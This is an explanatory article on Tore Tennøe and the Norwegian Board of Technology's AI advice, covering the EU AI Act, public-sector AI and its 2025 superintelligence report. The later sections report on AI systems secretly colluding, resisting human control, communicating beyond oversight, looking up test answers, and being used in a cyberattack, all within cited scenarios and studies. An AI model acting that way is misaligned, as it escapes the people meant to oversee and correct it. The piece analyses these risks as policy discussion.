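# Tore Tennøe and the Norwegian Board of Technology on artificial intelligence

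## Who is Tore Tennøe, and what does the Norwegian Board of Technology do?

Tore Tennøe is the director of the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), a small public body in Oslo that advises Norway's parliament, the Storting, on new technology. The board does technology assessment, which means studying how a technology is likely to affect society early enough for politicians to act on the findings. A growing share of its publications are about artificial intelligence, including a 2018 plan for AI in Norway, a 2024 report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) and a 2025 report on superintelligence. A 2026 report on data centres set off a public quarrel.

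Tennøe has worked at the board for nearly all of its existence. *Our foreign partners* (2021), an interview with him by the Rathenau Instituut, the board's Dutch counterpart, dates his directorship from 2001, but the job was less settled at first. *Teknologirådet* (2002), a white paper to the Storting from the trade ministry (Nærings- og handelsdepartementet), reported that the board had no permanent employees and hired help from neighbouring ethics committees. *Evaluering av Teknologirådet* (Langfeldt, Ramberg and Tømte, 2011), the first evaluation of the board, describes Tennøe as head of the secretariat from 2001, but the secretariat did not get its first permanent head until January 2003.

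As director, Tennøe signs the annual report with the chair and speaks and writes publicly for the board. Teknologirådet (2023) counted 57 talks by him and his staff in its report for 2022. His conference slides, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, covered both the promise and the faults of generative AI for public services. On the promise, he cited an ageing population and a figure from the consulting firm BCG of work done 25% faster and 40% better. The faults he listed were that models invent facts, discriminate and learn from data that are not Norwegian. He also answers critics in the press. Frisch (2026) called for the board's closure in *Teknologirådet bør legges ned* on the technology news site Digi.no, and Tennøe (2026) replied there four days later with *Norge trenger teknologiråd*.

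Tennøe told the Rathenau Instituut that his slogan is "don't be boring!" He wants advice that specifies who should do what and who should take the lead, and he thinks a board that is careful in its analysis can be bold in presenting it. Some of the people whom Langfeldt and colleagues interviewed worried that a sharp message gets attention but may lose the board its reputation for neutrality. The evaluators answered that the board can be politically neutral without being neutral on each issue, since its statutes require it to take a stand.

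### Mandate, money and independence

The idea for the Norwegian Board of Technology came from the Storting, Norway's parliament. In 1996, while dealing with a report on IT policy, a parliamentary committee pointed to Denmark's technology board and asked the Storting's presidium to consider models for a Norwegian one. A minority of the presidium wanted the new body to be independent of the government, but the majority left the matter to the government because very few public bodies answer to the Storting. The government founded the board by royal decree on 30 April 1999.

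The first statutes asked the board to assess technological development and encourage public debate. New statutes in November 2000 went further, asking it to "take a stand" on the challenges and opportunities of new technology in all areas of society and to propose measures. The trade ministry, which had just taken over responsibility for the board, also expanded it from 10 to 15 members to make room for more technologists and wanted to move the secretariat to Trondheim. The Storting insisted on treating the changes as a separate matter. A new government dropped the relocation plan but kept the new statement of purpose, and the Storting accepted this in April 2002. The board still opened its description of itself with the same statement in its 2022 report.

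The King formally appoints the members, but in practice the government chooses them. They serve for up to four years and can serve a second term. They come from universities, business and public life, and normally meet five times a year. The current term runs from 2025 to 2028, according to mnemonic, a security company whose head of research is a member. Members of parliament cannot sit on the board. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2012 overview by the European network of such bodies, gives the reason that nobody should advise themselves. One member had to be excluded in 2009 after winning a seat in parliament.

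The board is a small organization, with eight permanent employees and an income of 11.5 million kroner in 2022. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries provided 10.9 million of that, but the Research Council of Norway supervises the administration. Langfeldt and colleagues found that the ministry's grant came as a lump sum without instructions, and that the people they interviewed regarded the board as independent.

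One episode tested this. When the government proposed a larger grant for 2009, it also said the grant letter would specify that the board assesses technology's potential for innovation and value creation. The statutes let the board choose its own questions, and the board held that only the Storting could change its mandate. The ministry replied that it had only meant to say what it cared about. The evaluators found no practical effect, which is reassuring, though it doesn't show how the board would fare against a ministry that pressed harder.

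The board gives advice but does not regulate or make decisions. Its only formal tie to the Storting is a duty in the statutes to pass on its results. Any influence it has depends on others taking up its proposals.

### How a project runs

According to the evaluation, technology assessment is inherently hard to time, because nobody can foresee the consequences of a technology well until people are using it, and by then it is very hard to change. Much of the board's procedure is an attempt to choose subjects early and get enough different people to look at them. The fullest descriptions of this procedure date from 2011 and 2012, so details such as the number of meetings may have changed since.

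Every second year the board invited research institutes, companies, public agencies, politicians and private citizens to propose projects. The 2010 round drew 74 proposals and led to nine projects. The secretariat listed the proposals with short descriptions, and the board's appointed members picked about 20 for a closer look. Staff then judged these by criteria such as importance to society, the role of technology and political interest, and consulted members of parliament informally. The board members made the final choice at a workshop near the end of the year. They kept some capacity free so that the board could take up unforeseen topics at any meeting.

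For many projects, the board next appoints an expert group. The secretariat recruits experts from different institutions and disciplines, including people who know the subject from experience, such as disabled people. At least one board member takes part. The group normally meets four to six times according to Langfeldt and colleagues, or six to eight times according to EPTA, over four to twelve months. It helps shape the project, weighs opportunities against problems and proposes measures.

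A project manager from the secretariat leads the expert group and writes the report, and the experts comment on drafts. The secretariat also gathers new evidence. For its work on online health services, it surveyed what the public wanted, ran focus groups with patient organisations and presented the results to the experts. Sometimes the experts cannot agree. A project on carbon funds ended in two reports. The one on a fund for climate technology made recommendations that every expert supported, while the one on a fund for emission cuts only set out arguments for and against the alternatives.

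The last step is to reach the politicians. According to EPTA, most projects ended with a four-page summary for the Storting containing clear recommendations, and the board presented the results to the relevant standing committee, often alongside an open meeting in parliament. It then took them to the government and the press.

In a project on commercial tracking, the board examined how public agencies' websites passed data about visitors to companies such as Google and Facebook. It published a first report in March 2021, presented it to the minister for digitalisation and followed up with a wider survey in January 2022. By the board's own account, two public commissions and the Storting used the work, and several agencies voluntarily changed their tracking tools after reading the report.

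### Whose view a report expresses

An expert group's recommendations are its own, which matters to anyone quoting "the board". EPTA describes the board as normally delegating conclusions to the group, and Langfeldt and colleagues add that the appointed members cannot overrule the group if they disagree, though up to 2011 they had never had occasion to try. The members are therefore more responsible for the choice of subject than for a report's conclusions. The wording is largely the secretariat's, which gives the staff influence over emphasis and probably more say than the list of experts on the first page suggests.

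Reports without an expert group are based on the secretariat's own analysis, within priorities set by the members. Tennøe's talks and newspaper articles express his own views, though he does not always make clear whose view he is giving. In his reply on Digi.no, he credited the assessment of data centres to "our expert group" and then wrote that "we" consider them important infrastructure. The site labelled the whole article as the writer's opinion.

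### Trends, scenarios and joint reports

Besides its full projects, the board presents a handful of technology trends around each new year to the Storting's technology group, for which it also acts as secretariat. Staff collect candidates during the year, discuss them in internal seminars and at a board meeting, and consult members and outside experts on the selection. The 2022 edition had six trends, including gene editing, cryptocurrency and the metaverse (an immersive, three-dimensional internet). The 2026 edition examines five trends that the Storting can act on that year, all connected by great-power rivalry.

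The board expanded one trend, the metaverse, into a joint report with NIM, Norway's national human rights institution, in December 2022. The report explained the technology, described several possible futures and discussed the legal problems. Visitors to the launch could try on virtual reality headsets. The board returned to human rights in its 2025 report on superintelligence.

Scenario workshops start from descriptions of alternative futures, which an expert group has often written. Specialists, users, officials and suppliers then discuss them and suggest what to do. The aim is to make participants aware of choices ahead, and a good scenario need not come true. The board used the method in five projects between 2001 and 2011, on subjects from road traffic to old age, and used it again for a 2020 report on dementia care in 2035. In 2022 it gathered lay people and interested parties to comment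 on scenarios for Relink, an international research project on whether households are a weak link in a country's digital security.

The board's statutes require it to involve ordinary citizens, a central part of the Danish model that inspired the board. It held three lay conferences between 2000 and 2003, where citizens advised decision-makers on stem cells, home heating and IT for older people. The 2011 evaluation found that the board had since shifted from such work towards expert groups. However, the board lists a recent workshop in which 26 citizens discussed AI in public services.

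The board also writes with its sister institutions in the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network. The network's yearly report combines members' contributions on a single theme, such as generative AI in 2023 and energy in 2025. For 2024, when the Norwegian board led the international work, the theme was AI and democracy, and 19 organisations contributed. Representatives of 27 parliaments discussed the subject at an accompanying conference in the Storting on 21 October. In its annual report for 2024, the board called the conference the high point of the year.

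### Trying out AI on its own work

The board has also tested generative AI on its own work. Its staff read, summarise, interview, write and present, tasks that generative AI is supposed to speed up. After workshops with EPTA colleagues in Svalbard and Copenhagen in 2024, the board began systematic tests of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2025. The tests covered all stages of a project, from spotting trends, studying literature and writing reports to preparing speeches and newspaper articles.

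The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026) presents the results from 35 case studies completed in autumn 2025. Staff used AI to map experts and stakeholders, scan the horizon for new developments, develop scenarios and run "virtual expert groups". Project managers reported how they thought this affected time use and the work's reliability, relevance and legitimacy, which are three standards for technology assessment.

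AI helped most with discussing ideas early in a project and with well-defined tasks such as summaries, translation and meeting notes. Productivity, relevance and overall quality improved less than the board had expected. The gains fell far short of a revolution in knowledge work, the phrase at the top of Tennøe's slides. These are a small staff's impressions of 2025 models, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The board calls the findings preliminary and plans to keep testing.

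Legitimacy is the hardest standard for a virtual expert group to meet. A model may well produce useful objections to a draft, but it cannot provide people with different interests who have argued over the recommendations and are prepared to stand behind them, which is part of the reason for having a real group.

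## What has the board advised on AI rules and on AI in public services?

In 2018, two years before the Norwegian government had an AI strategy, the Norwegian Board of Technology published its own plan, *Artificial Intelligence*. It describes how machines had learned to interpret text, speech and images, and could therefore do advanced work faster and more cheaply than people. The board expected gains for the economy and welfare services, but also saw a threat to citizens' rights and a risk of greater inequality. It argued that Norway needed a national strategy and made 14 proposals on, among other things, the expertise the country would need, the use of personal data and the direction AI development should take.

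The government's strategy followed in 2020, with 51 measures. On personal data and the direction of AI development, it adopted ethical principles on privacy, equality, transparency and safety from the European Commission's expert group on AI. It also promised to review laws that stood in the way of useful AI and to help collect Norwegian language data. The board had asked for a strategy, but many other countries were writing them at the time, so Norway might well have written one anyway.

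The National Audit Office of Norway's report to the Storting, *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), found that the strategy committed no money to AI. The digitalisation ministry said it had completed or started most of the measures, but nobody had systematically evaluated them. The review of obstructive laws never took place. The ministry replied that the strategy had not called for a broad review and that each ministry should judge the need for itself.

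In October, Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the government will rewrite the strategy because, in the digitalisation minister's words, the technology is very powerful and moving very fast.

### The 2024 report on generative AI

The board had reached a similar conclusion about its own plan three years earlier. It thought large language models had brought an "iPhone moment" for AI, since they were advanced, easy to use and useful for almost anything. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. The board also thought regulation was falling behind. Companies were building language models into everyday software, and any program built on an unreliable model inherits the model's faults.

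The board invited seven experts to work out which questions mattered most for the Norwegian authorities and recommend what to do. The experts first met in March 2023. The board launched the result, *Generativ kunstig intelligens i Norge*, at an open online meeting on 30 May 2024, where a state secretary from the digitalisation ministry and three members of parliament took part.

The expert group made twelve recommendations. The first seven are about supervising AI, helping public bodies use it and building Norwegian infrastructure for it. The other five are about labelling, election campaigns, fact-checking, disinformation and AI security.

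Teknologirådet lists several official documents that refer to the report, including the government's digitalisation strategy and a Research Council report on high-performance computing. These references show that officials knew of the report, but not that they followed it.

### The EU AI Act and who should enforce it

Much of the Norwegian Board of Technology's advice starts from the EU AI Act, which the board presents as a solid foundation for regulation and a new opportunity for national policy, provided that Norway acts quickly. In a 2024 talk on generative AI in the public sector, Tennøe told his audience to "embrace" the Act and singled out its strict requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as education, welfare services, working life, the courts and migration. These requirements include human oversight, logs of how people use a system and an assessment of the harm it might do.

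The group's first recommendation was that existing regulators enforce the Act in their own sectors, with one strong central coordinator to help them. A health regulator understands hospitals but may have nobody who can analyse a language model, and it would be wasteful for every regulator to hire such people. The government has since chosen the communications authority, Nkom, as coordinator. But Nkom and the sector regulators cannot enforce the Act until it becomes Norwegian law, which has taken longer than planned.

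Norway is outside the EU, so the Act does not bind it automatically. The EU and its partners must first add it to the EEA Agreement, the treaty that brings Norway into the single market. According to a December 2024 ministry note on Europalov, a website that tracks EU legislation in Norway, this requires a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement. Norway's acceptance then takes effect only once the Storting has consented. Norway also needs its own statute.

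The ministry put a draft out for consultation on 30 June 2025 and received just under 150 replies. It chose the simplest method. The EU regulation would itself apply as Norwegian law, as the technology industry group TEK Norge explains in its reply, *Høringssvar* (2025). TEK Norge supported the draft's aim of combining responsible use with innovation. In *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), NIM, the human rights institution that has written reports with the board, welcomed the Act and a parallel proposal to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

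The government wanted the law in force from late summer 2026. Meanwhile, the EU was amending parts of the Act. It adopted the amendments on 8 July and they took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Norway's government decided to consult on these changes too.

In *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, a report for the news agency NTB, Estep (2026) quoted Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, as aiming to present a bill in spring 2027. That timing depends on negotiations with the EU over how to adapt the Act to the EEA. Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reported that the new consultation opened on 30 October 2026.

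Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Because of the delay, Norwegian companies have no such duties at home, although they must follow the EU's rules if their systems are for use in the EU. Tung stressed that AI was still regulated by laws on data protection, crime and copyright. That is correct, but those laws do not replace the specific duties that Tennøe wanted Norway to adopt.

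The EU's amendments postponed some of the Act's safety requirements, so Norway may be less far behind than it appears from the dates. According to Teige, the Norwegian consultation paper attributes the postponement to slow progress on technical standards, guidance and national supervision. The expert group had put supervision first on its list more than two years earlier. Teige also notes that Norway had no vote on the rules. Norway can mainly choose how to supervise and support the people who must follow them, and most of the group's first seven recommendations are about this.

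### An incubator and a problem-solver

The AI Act requires regulatory sandboxes, in which organisations develop and test AI systems under a regulator's guidance. The group wanted to go further, and its second recommendation was a national sandbox under the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency that would also serve as an incubator for public administration. One tool it might produce, according to Tennøe's slides, would summarise replies to public consultations. Almost every ministry could use such a tool, and it makes little sense for each to develop its own.

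Norway already had a narrower sandbox, which the Data Protection Authority opened in November 2020 to help organisations with privacy questions. The National Audit Office of Norway found its record mixed. Only five government projects had taken part. There were relatively few applicants, and the authority lacked the capacity for more projects. The auditors interviewed two of the participating agencies, and one was disappointed that it never got an answer to its question. Lessons from one project rarely seemed to help others.

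This supports the group's case for an incubator that builds things other agencies can reuse. It also suggests a new sandbox could easily have the same problems as the old one if it has too few staff or leaves participants to spread the lessons themselves.

In June 2026 the government launched KI Norge, a national centre for responsible and innovative AI, which is to include an AI sandbox. Its director is Hans Christian Holte, a former head of Nav, the labour and welfare administration (Stenseng, 2026, *Hans Christian Holte om kunstig intelligens, Nav-exit og Norges digitale veivalg*). KI Norge comes close to the second recommendation, but it serves business and research as well as public bodies. Besides the sandbox, its main tasks are guidance and cooperation. It could do both well without producing the shared tools the group had in mind.

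The third recommendation was a "problem-solver" network for public bodies. It would sit under Skate, a forum of agency directors that advises the minister and the Digitalisation Agency. To explain the idea, Tennøe asked when a Nav chatbot is reliable enough. Without a common answer, one agency may release a chatbot that another would consider unsafe, and a third may do nothing for fear of getting it wrong.

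The audit gives good reason to think the need is real. About 40% of the officials who answered a survey about their AI systems said protecting privacy was difficult while developing them. Many agencies were struggling separately with nearly the same legal questions, and the Digitalisation Agency wanted a more uniform reading of the law.

A network can only partly solve this, however. Nav had no clear legal basis for processing personal data in this kind of work. The Data Protection Authority pointed this out in January 2022, and the matter was still unresolved when the auditors reported in 2024. Directors cannot fix that by sharing experience, because it requires a change in the law. Each Norwegian ministry is also responsible for AI in its own sector, so a network would have to persuade agencies that it has no power to instruct.

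### Norwegian data, computers and language models

Recommendations four to seven are about infrastructure. The group was concerned that a few large technology companies hold most of the knowledge about generative AI and decide how it works. Their models also need large amounts of good Norwegian data to work well in Norwegian. This matters to public agencies because the Language Act requires them to use and strengthen both written forms of Norwegian and the Sami languages.

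The fourth recommendation would give the National Library a mandate to make Norwegian data available and to pay the rights holders, since much of the best Norwegian text is in copyrighted books and newspapers. The group also wanted Norway to manage access strategically instead of letting anyone have the data. Restrictions give Norway more bargaining power, but they may leave its citizens with worse services from foreign models, because ordinary commercial models will become better at Norwegian the more freely developers can use the data.

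In 2020, the government promised to help collect language data. Four years later, the Ministry of Culture and Equality told the auditors that work remained, and that copyright and access to computing power were obstacles.

The group's fifth recommendation was for more powerful supercomputers in Norway, which it wanted the state to treat as national infrastructure. Norway had a shared high-performance computing service, Sigma2, but it mainly served researchers. The digitalisation ministry said in 2024 that it wanted other sectors to use it more. Supercomputers also need electricity, and the board's later work on data centres encountered conflict over who should get it.

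Sixth, the group wanted the state to develop and run Norwegian language models as a shared national service. The audit offers some support for this, since small agencies found digital infrastructure expensive and several asked for common solutions. But it also shows that the agencies disagreed about how to set up a national cloud service recommended by Norway's security authority, partly because several had already invested in commercial services. A state language model could meet the same resistance. An agency that has built its routines around Microsoft's assistant would need a strong reason to switch, and the model being Norwegian might not be enough.

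The seventh recommendation is to have a research institution develop quality criteria for language models in Norway. It is more modest than the other three and perhaps the least risky of the four. Agencies told the auditors that validating models was one of their difficulties. Tests of how well a model handles Norwegian would help them choose between products, even if Norway never built a competitive model itself.

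The audit covers 2018 to 2023 and describes the shortages the expert group was responding to. For these four recommendations, it is better evidence that the problems existed than of the authorities' progress since then in solving them.

### What AI could do for public services

Tennøe argues for using generative AI in the public sector largely because Norway's population is ageing. According to his slides, the number of Norwegians over 80 will double by 2040, and AI could do work equivalent to 155,000 full-time public-sector jobs. He suggested that AI could help more people make expert judgements, with nurses taking on some of doctors' work, and raised the idea of a chatbot for welfare benefits.

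The figure of 155,000 is uncertain. The audit, which also uses it, traces it to a 2023 report by the consulting firm Menon. Menon asked GPT-4 to estimate how much AI could be used in different kinds of jobs, then multiplied the answers by employment figures. Menon warned that the result was imprecise, and nobody had measured such savings in real offices. In October 2025 the auditors revised their footnote to make the uncertainty clearer.

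The auditors wrote to about 200 government agencies and state-owned companies and found that fewer than half had any experience with AI. Of those that did, 56% had tried only one to three projects. More than half of the systems used only simple models, and AI had made an agency significantly more productive in only a few cases.

The audit does not refute Tennøe, because it left out ordinary use of products like ChatGPT and ended in 2023, so it missed most of the technology he was talking about. Most agencies that used AI also thought they were largely achieving their goals. Still, the audit suggests that turning a promising tool into measurable savings is slow and depends on data, legal clarity and managers who are willing to change routines.

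Tennøe also warned that AI can invent facts, discriminate, be unpredictable, and have goals and values that differ from ours. Nobody fully understands how it works, which makes it hard to give reasons for a decision. This is a particular problem for public administration, because people who cannot find out why an agency turned them down have little chance of appealing successfully.

The last item on his list of advice was to "be the human in the loop", bringing critical thinking, ethics and responsibility. The audit is a useful test of this advice because the four systems it examined in detail, at the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, the public pension fund and St. Olavs Hospital, all supported decisions made by people. The project teams assumed that having a person decide, together with running the same calculation for everyone, would ensure equal treatment. None had analysed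 whether its system worked equally well for different groups.

The auditors objected that a system can discriminate even when it only advises a human. This seems right, because a caseworker who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the system makes more mistakes about immigrants than about other applicants. Somebody has to compare the results across many cases. The risk assessments and logs that Tennøe wanted from the AI Act could help with that, and they seem more important than having a human make the final decision. Fewer than half of the organisations whose systems used personal data had guidelines that covered testing for bias.

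The auditors called the ministry's overall effort "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism. They blamed weak coordination in particular, which the expert group's first three recommendations are also meant to fix. The minister had set a target for 80% of the public sector to have started using AI by 2025, which an agency could meet with a single poorly tested chatbot.

### Hospitals, schools and citizens

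AI had come furthest in the health part of the public sector. Organisations under the health ministry reported 111 AI systems to the auditors, more than those under any other ministry, and the hospital trusts used the most advanced models. At St. Olavs Hospital, for example, a microscope with built-in AI classifies cells for cancer diagnosis, and specialists check the results. The auditors cited rich health registers, strong research groups and clear instructions from the ministry as likely reasons for the sector's lead.

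The board's 2022 report on this subject identifies six trends in the clinical use of AI and discusses the opportunities and challenges of each. The board's project description, *Artificial intelligence in clinical health care*, gives the goal as improving political and public discussion of the future health service. The report therefore had a different purpose from the 2024 one, which made recommendations to named institutions.

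The board has given schools less attention. It listed the effect of language models on schools and education among the topics for its generative AI project in 2023, and Tennøe's slides list education as a high-risk area under the AI Act, but none of the project's twelve recommendations is about schools. The board's work on education has focused more on adults. In a 2020 report on lifelong learning, it expected new technology to radically change more than 800,000 Norwegian jobs, and it later led testing of a foresight tool for career advisers.

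The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) summarises a workshop the board held with 26 citizens on what they expected of AI in public services and how they felt about it. The workshop was part of the board's "democracy lab" for AI. The board says AI may come to play a significant role in life events such as having a child, needing mental health support and looking for a job. It reasoned that the government wants to do more with limited resources, that AI could change public services fundamentally, and that experts alone should not decide where to use it.

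A group of 26 is too small to show what Norwegians in general think, but it can bring out considerations that a survey would miss, especially when people discuss particular situations. Someone may be happy for a chatbot to explain parental leave but strongly object to one that answers a person in a mental health crisis. A single question about trust in AI would not reveal that difference.

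## What risks does the board see for democracy, security and human control?

The first seven of the 2024 expert group's twelve recommendations are mostly about using generative AI well under supervision, and the last five are about people who use it to deceive or attack others. Convincing fake recordings, pictures and videos had become much easier to make, so the Norwegian Board of Technology expected more advanced fraud, abuse and disinformation. By the end of 2025, the board was also asking who would control AI systems more capable than people.

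### Elections and disinformation

The group's eighth recommendation was that Norwegian authorities draw up guidelines for labelling AI-generated content. A newspaper or political party will probably label a synthetic picture if the guidelines call for it, but someone who forges a recording of a candidate will not. If people get used to seeing labels, an unlabelled forgery might look more credible.

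The ninth recommendation was that the political parties agree on rules for using generative AI in election campaigns, in time for the 2025 parliamentary election. Parties can agree on rules faster than the Storting can pass a law, and they have a strong incentive to expose a rival who breaks them. But the agreement would not bind anonymous accounts or foreign governments.

In response, the group recommended strengthening Faktisk.no, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, or setting up an independent national centre for verifying sources (recommendation 10). It also wanted investment in tools for verifying content in Norwegian. Recommendation 11, under the heading "psychological defence", was for a national function that identifies foreign disinformation campaigns and gives advice on them. Sweden has had an agency for this since 2022.

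A state body that judges what is disinformation could easily end up policing political opinion. The group reduced that risk by limiting the function to identifying disinformation from foreign actors and giving advice, though it is often hard to tell whether a campaign is foreign before investigating it. The board returned to this conflict in a report on how authorities weigh national security against human rights, using a possible American ban on TikTok as the example.

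The board also ran a project on the elections of 2024, when half of the world's population was due to vote. In the policy brief that followed, the board reported that people had used AI in campaigns across the globe to amplify political messages, create forgeries and spread disinformation on a larger scale. Amplifying a message is ordinary campaigning with a new tool, so campaign rules would have to distinguish it from forgery. Widespread use also doesn't show that AI changed how people voted, which is much harder to measure.

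### National security and autonomous weapons

The group's twelfth recommendation was to strengthen Norway's work on AI security. The group wanted a formal national capacity to analyse threats and develop risk scenarios. It also wanted Norway to form its own positions on global AI governance and get a seat in the EU's new governing bodies.

The government has recently begun work on the first part. In October 2026 it was preparing an AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). On 13 November the digitalisation ministry announced a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's basic security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*).

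Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet, leads the group, which is to deliver its advice by 1 March. Its subjects range from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control. The government will use the advice in its new AI strategy and in a revised national security strategy. The group's work is close to the threat analysis that the board's experts asked for, but they wanted a lasting capacity, which a committee with three and a half months to work can only recommend.

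The board has published little on autonomous weapons. Its English list of publications includes no report on them, and the 2025 report on superintelligence mentions them only in passing, as an example of AI systems that act on their own and as one of several present dangers that deserve more attention. That report also discusses military rivalry between states, but in a scenario set in 2030.

### What the board means by superintelligence

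The board's fullest account of losing control of AI is its December 2025 report with NIM, the human rights institution, titled in English *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (Teknologirådet og NIM, 2025). Two staff members from the board and three from NIM led the project. In the foreword, Tennøe and NIM's director, Kai Spurkland, call responsible development of powerful AI an urgent democratic challenge.

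The board and NIM define superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the human level. They borrow three varieties from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine might do everything a person can do, but much faster. It might coordinate many intelligent systems that together outperform people. Or it might be smarter, and see patterns that people cannot. The board and NIM add that a superintelligence would act autonomously, work across subjects and improve itself, but need not be conscious.

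By this definition, a program that beats every human at the board game Go is not superintelligent, because it cannot transfer its skill to anything else. The definition is less helpful for deciding when a general system counts as superintelligent, because it includes no test. One of the report's scenarios begins with researchers and companies that *claim* to have built superintelligence.

### Extinction, normal technology and hype

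The board and NIM present strongly opposing views on whether superintelligence is coming. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that it could manipulate the economy, infrastructure and biology, and that it would wipe out humanity. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the United States and China put winning ahead of safety, their AI systems secretly cooperate and humanity dies out. In the other, the two countries slow down and work together.

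By contrast, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology. They distinguish between developing a technology and using it, and expect practical obstacles to slow its use enough for people to keep control. Development needs energy, chips and data, any of which can run short. They also worry that talk of superintelligence distracts people from data security, copyright and concentrated power. Yann LeCun, until recently head of AI at Meta, objects that machines have no desire to dominate, because that desire comes from human evolution.

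LeCun's argument doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. A system that doesn't want power for its own sake could still resist control because control gets in the way of its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for society as a whole than for a laboratory, because hospitals and ministries adopt new tools slowly, while a company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready.

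The board and NIM do not choose between these views. They argue that stories of imminent superintelligence attract attention, investment and support for regulation, but also exaggerate how mature the technology is. Companies use these stories to get funding and political influence, and critics use them to make their warnings heard. This is a fair description of the incentives on both sides, but incentives don't show whether a warning is true, since a company that profits from saying its product is powerful may still be right.

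### Checking the evidence

The board and NIM judged the speed of progress largely from the work of METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In 2020, GPT-3 could handle tasks of about 15 seconds. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks of about an hour, and METR found that task length had doubled roughly every seven months.

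METR published this figure in March 2025, nine months before the report came out, so on the same trend it should have more than doubled by then. Three doublings from March 2025 would bring it to about eight hours in December 2026. The trend has held up well, since the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The board and NIM saw only some self-reinforcing mechanisms in the AI systems of 2025. Wold (2026) reports in *Trygg KI* that a year later, a leading AI company said AI was speeding up its own development so much that it had crossed the company's safety threshold. Wold argues against assuming that development will slow down by itself. The company's statement weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that self-improving AI lacks empirical support, but not their point about slow adoption, which fits what Norway's auditors found in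 government agencies.

The board and NIM were right to warn that test results can mislead. They cite more than 21,000 test runs of nine AI models, in which some models looked up the answers online or booked flights with the wrong credit card. They contrast this with a cyberattack that Chinese hackers carried out using Anthropic's models, with little human help. A system that is unreliable at ordinary work can still be dangerous, because an attacker needs only some attempts to succeed.

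The report mistakenly attributes two warnings from 2023 to the same open letter. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March, called for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. The argument that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war comes from a separate one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May.

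The difference matters because different people signed the two texts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement on extinction but not the call for a pause, while Elon Musk signed the call for a pause but not the statement. Treating the two texts as one hides the fact that someone could believe AI might kill everyone and still want to keep building it.

The report also makes a smaller error in stating that Musk's planned Grok 5 model will have six million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3 already had 175 billion. Neither error affects the analysis of human rights, but readers should check the background chapter before quoting it.

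### Four scenarios for 2030

The rest of the report describes four scenarios for 2030, which differ in who controls superintelligence. All of them assume a race led by the United States and China and an intelligence explosion before 2030, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. An explosion that early is an aggressive assumption. The report cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who put the chance of machines outperforming people at most kinds of tasks at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The scenarios are therefore better for comparing forms of control than for predicting 2030.

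Human rights law assigns most duties to states. A state must respect and provide for its citizens' rights, and citizens can hold it responsible in court. The board and NIM fear that superintelligence would disrupt this arrangement by adding an actor that is neither state nor citizen. The right to have a court review a decision is useful for comparing the scenarios, because people need it to enforce most of their other rights. This right requires a legal basis for the decision, reasons that somebody can check and an independent court.

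In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice warned that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy.

**Companies in control.** Norway buys superintelligent services from American or Chinese companies. People are enthusiastic at first because health queues get shorter and energy use falls. But the companies reveal little about how their systems work and deliver them "as is", which leaves the state responsible for any mistakes. Norwegian courts have no jurisdiction over the superintelligence, and the companies own the reasons for its decisions. A dissatisfied citizen may have to use a company's own complaints procedure.

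The board and NIM somewhat overstate the loss here. If a Norwegian welfare agency refuses a benefit on a foreign system's advice, the agency has still made the decision, and a Norwegian court could overturn it for lack of proper reasons. But the court could not find out why the system gave that advice, and judges might hesitate to overturn thousands of decisions if the country could no longer run its services without the system.

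In the scenario "States in control", the Norwegian government uses part of the oil fund to set up a national AI company, and by 2030 a Norwegian superintelligence helps with everything from budgets to health care. Citizens can sue the state, because it both controls the system and has human rights duties. But the system's decisions are still hard to check, and the economy depends on them so heavily that people may accept them even when no court can independently assess them.

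Rivalry with other states makes this worse. The government gets emergency powers, watches its citizens more closely and may suspend some rights. The board warned in 2020 that facial recognition could allow mass surveillance without the public noticing, and a state with superintelligence could combine such data with everything else it knows about a person. Courts and parliament would struggle to restrain a government that has much better information than they do.

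In the **global control** scenario, American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' superintelligences have started communicating without human involvement. The systems then produce identical scientific breakthroughs from both countries' confidential data. This frightens the great powers, which agree to slow development and partly roll back the most advanced models. A new international body bars the systems from contacting other states' systems, changing their own code or taking control of military forces unless a human is involved. Norway appoints an AI ambassador and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence".

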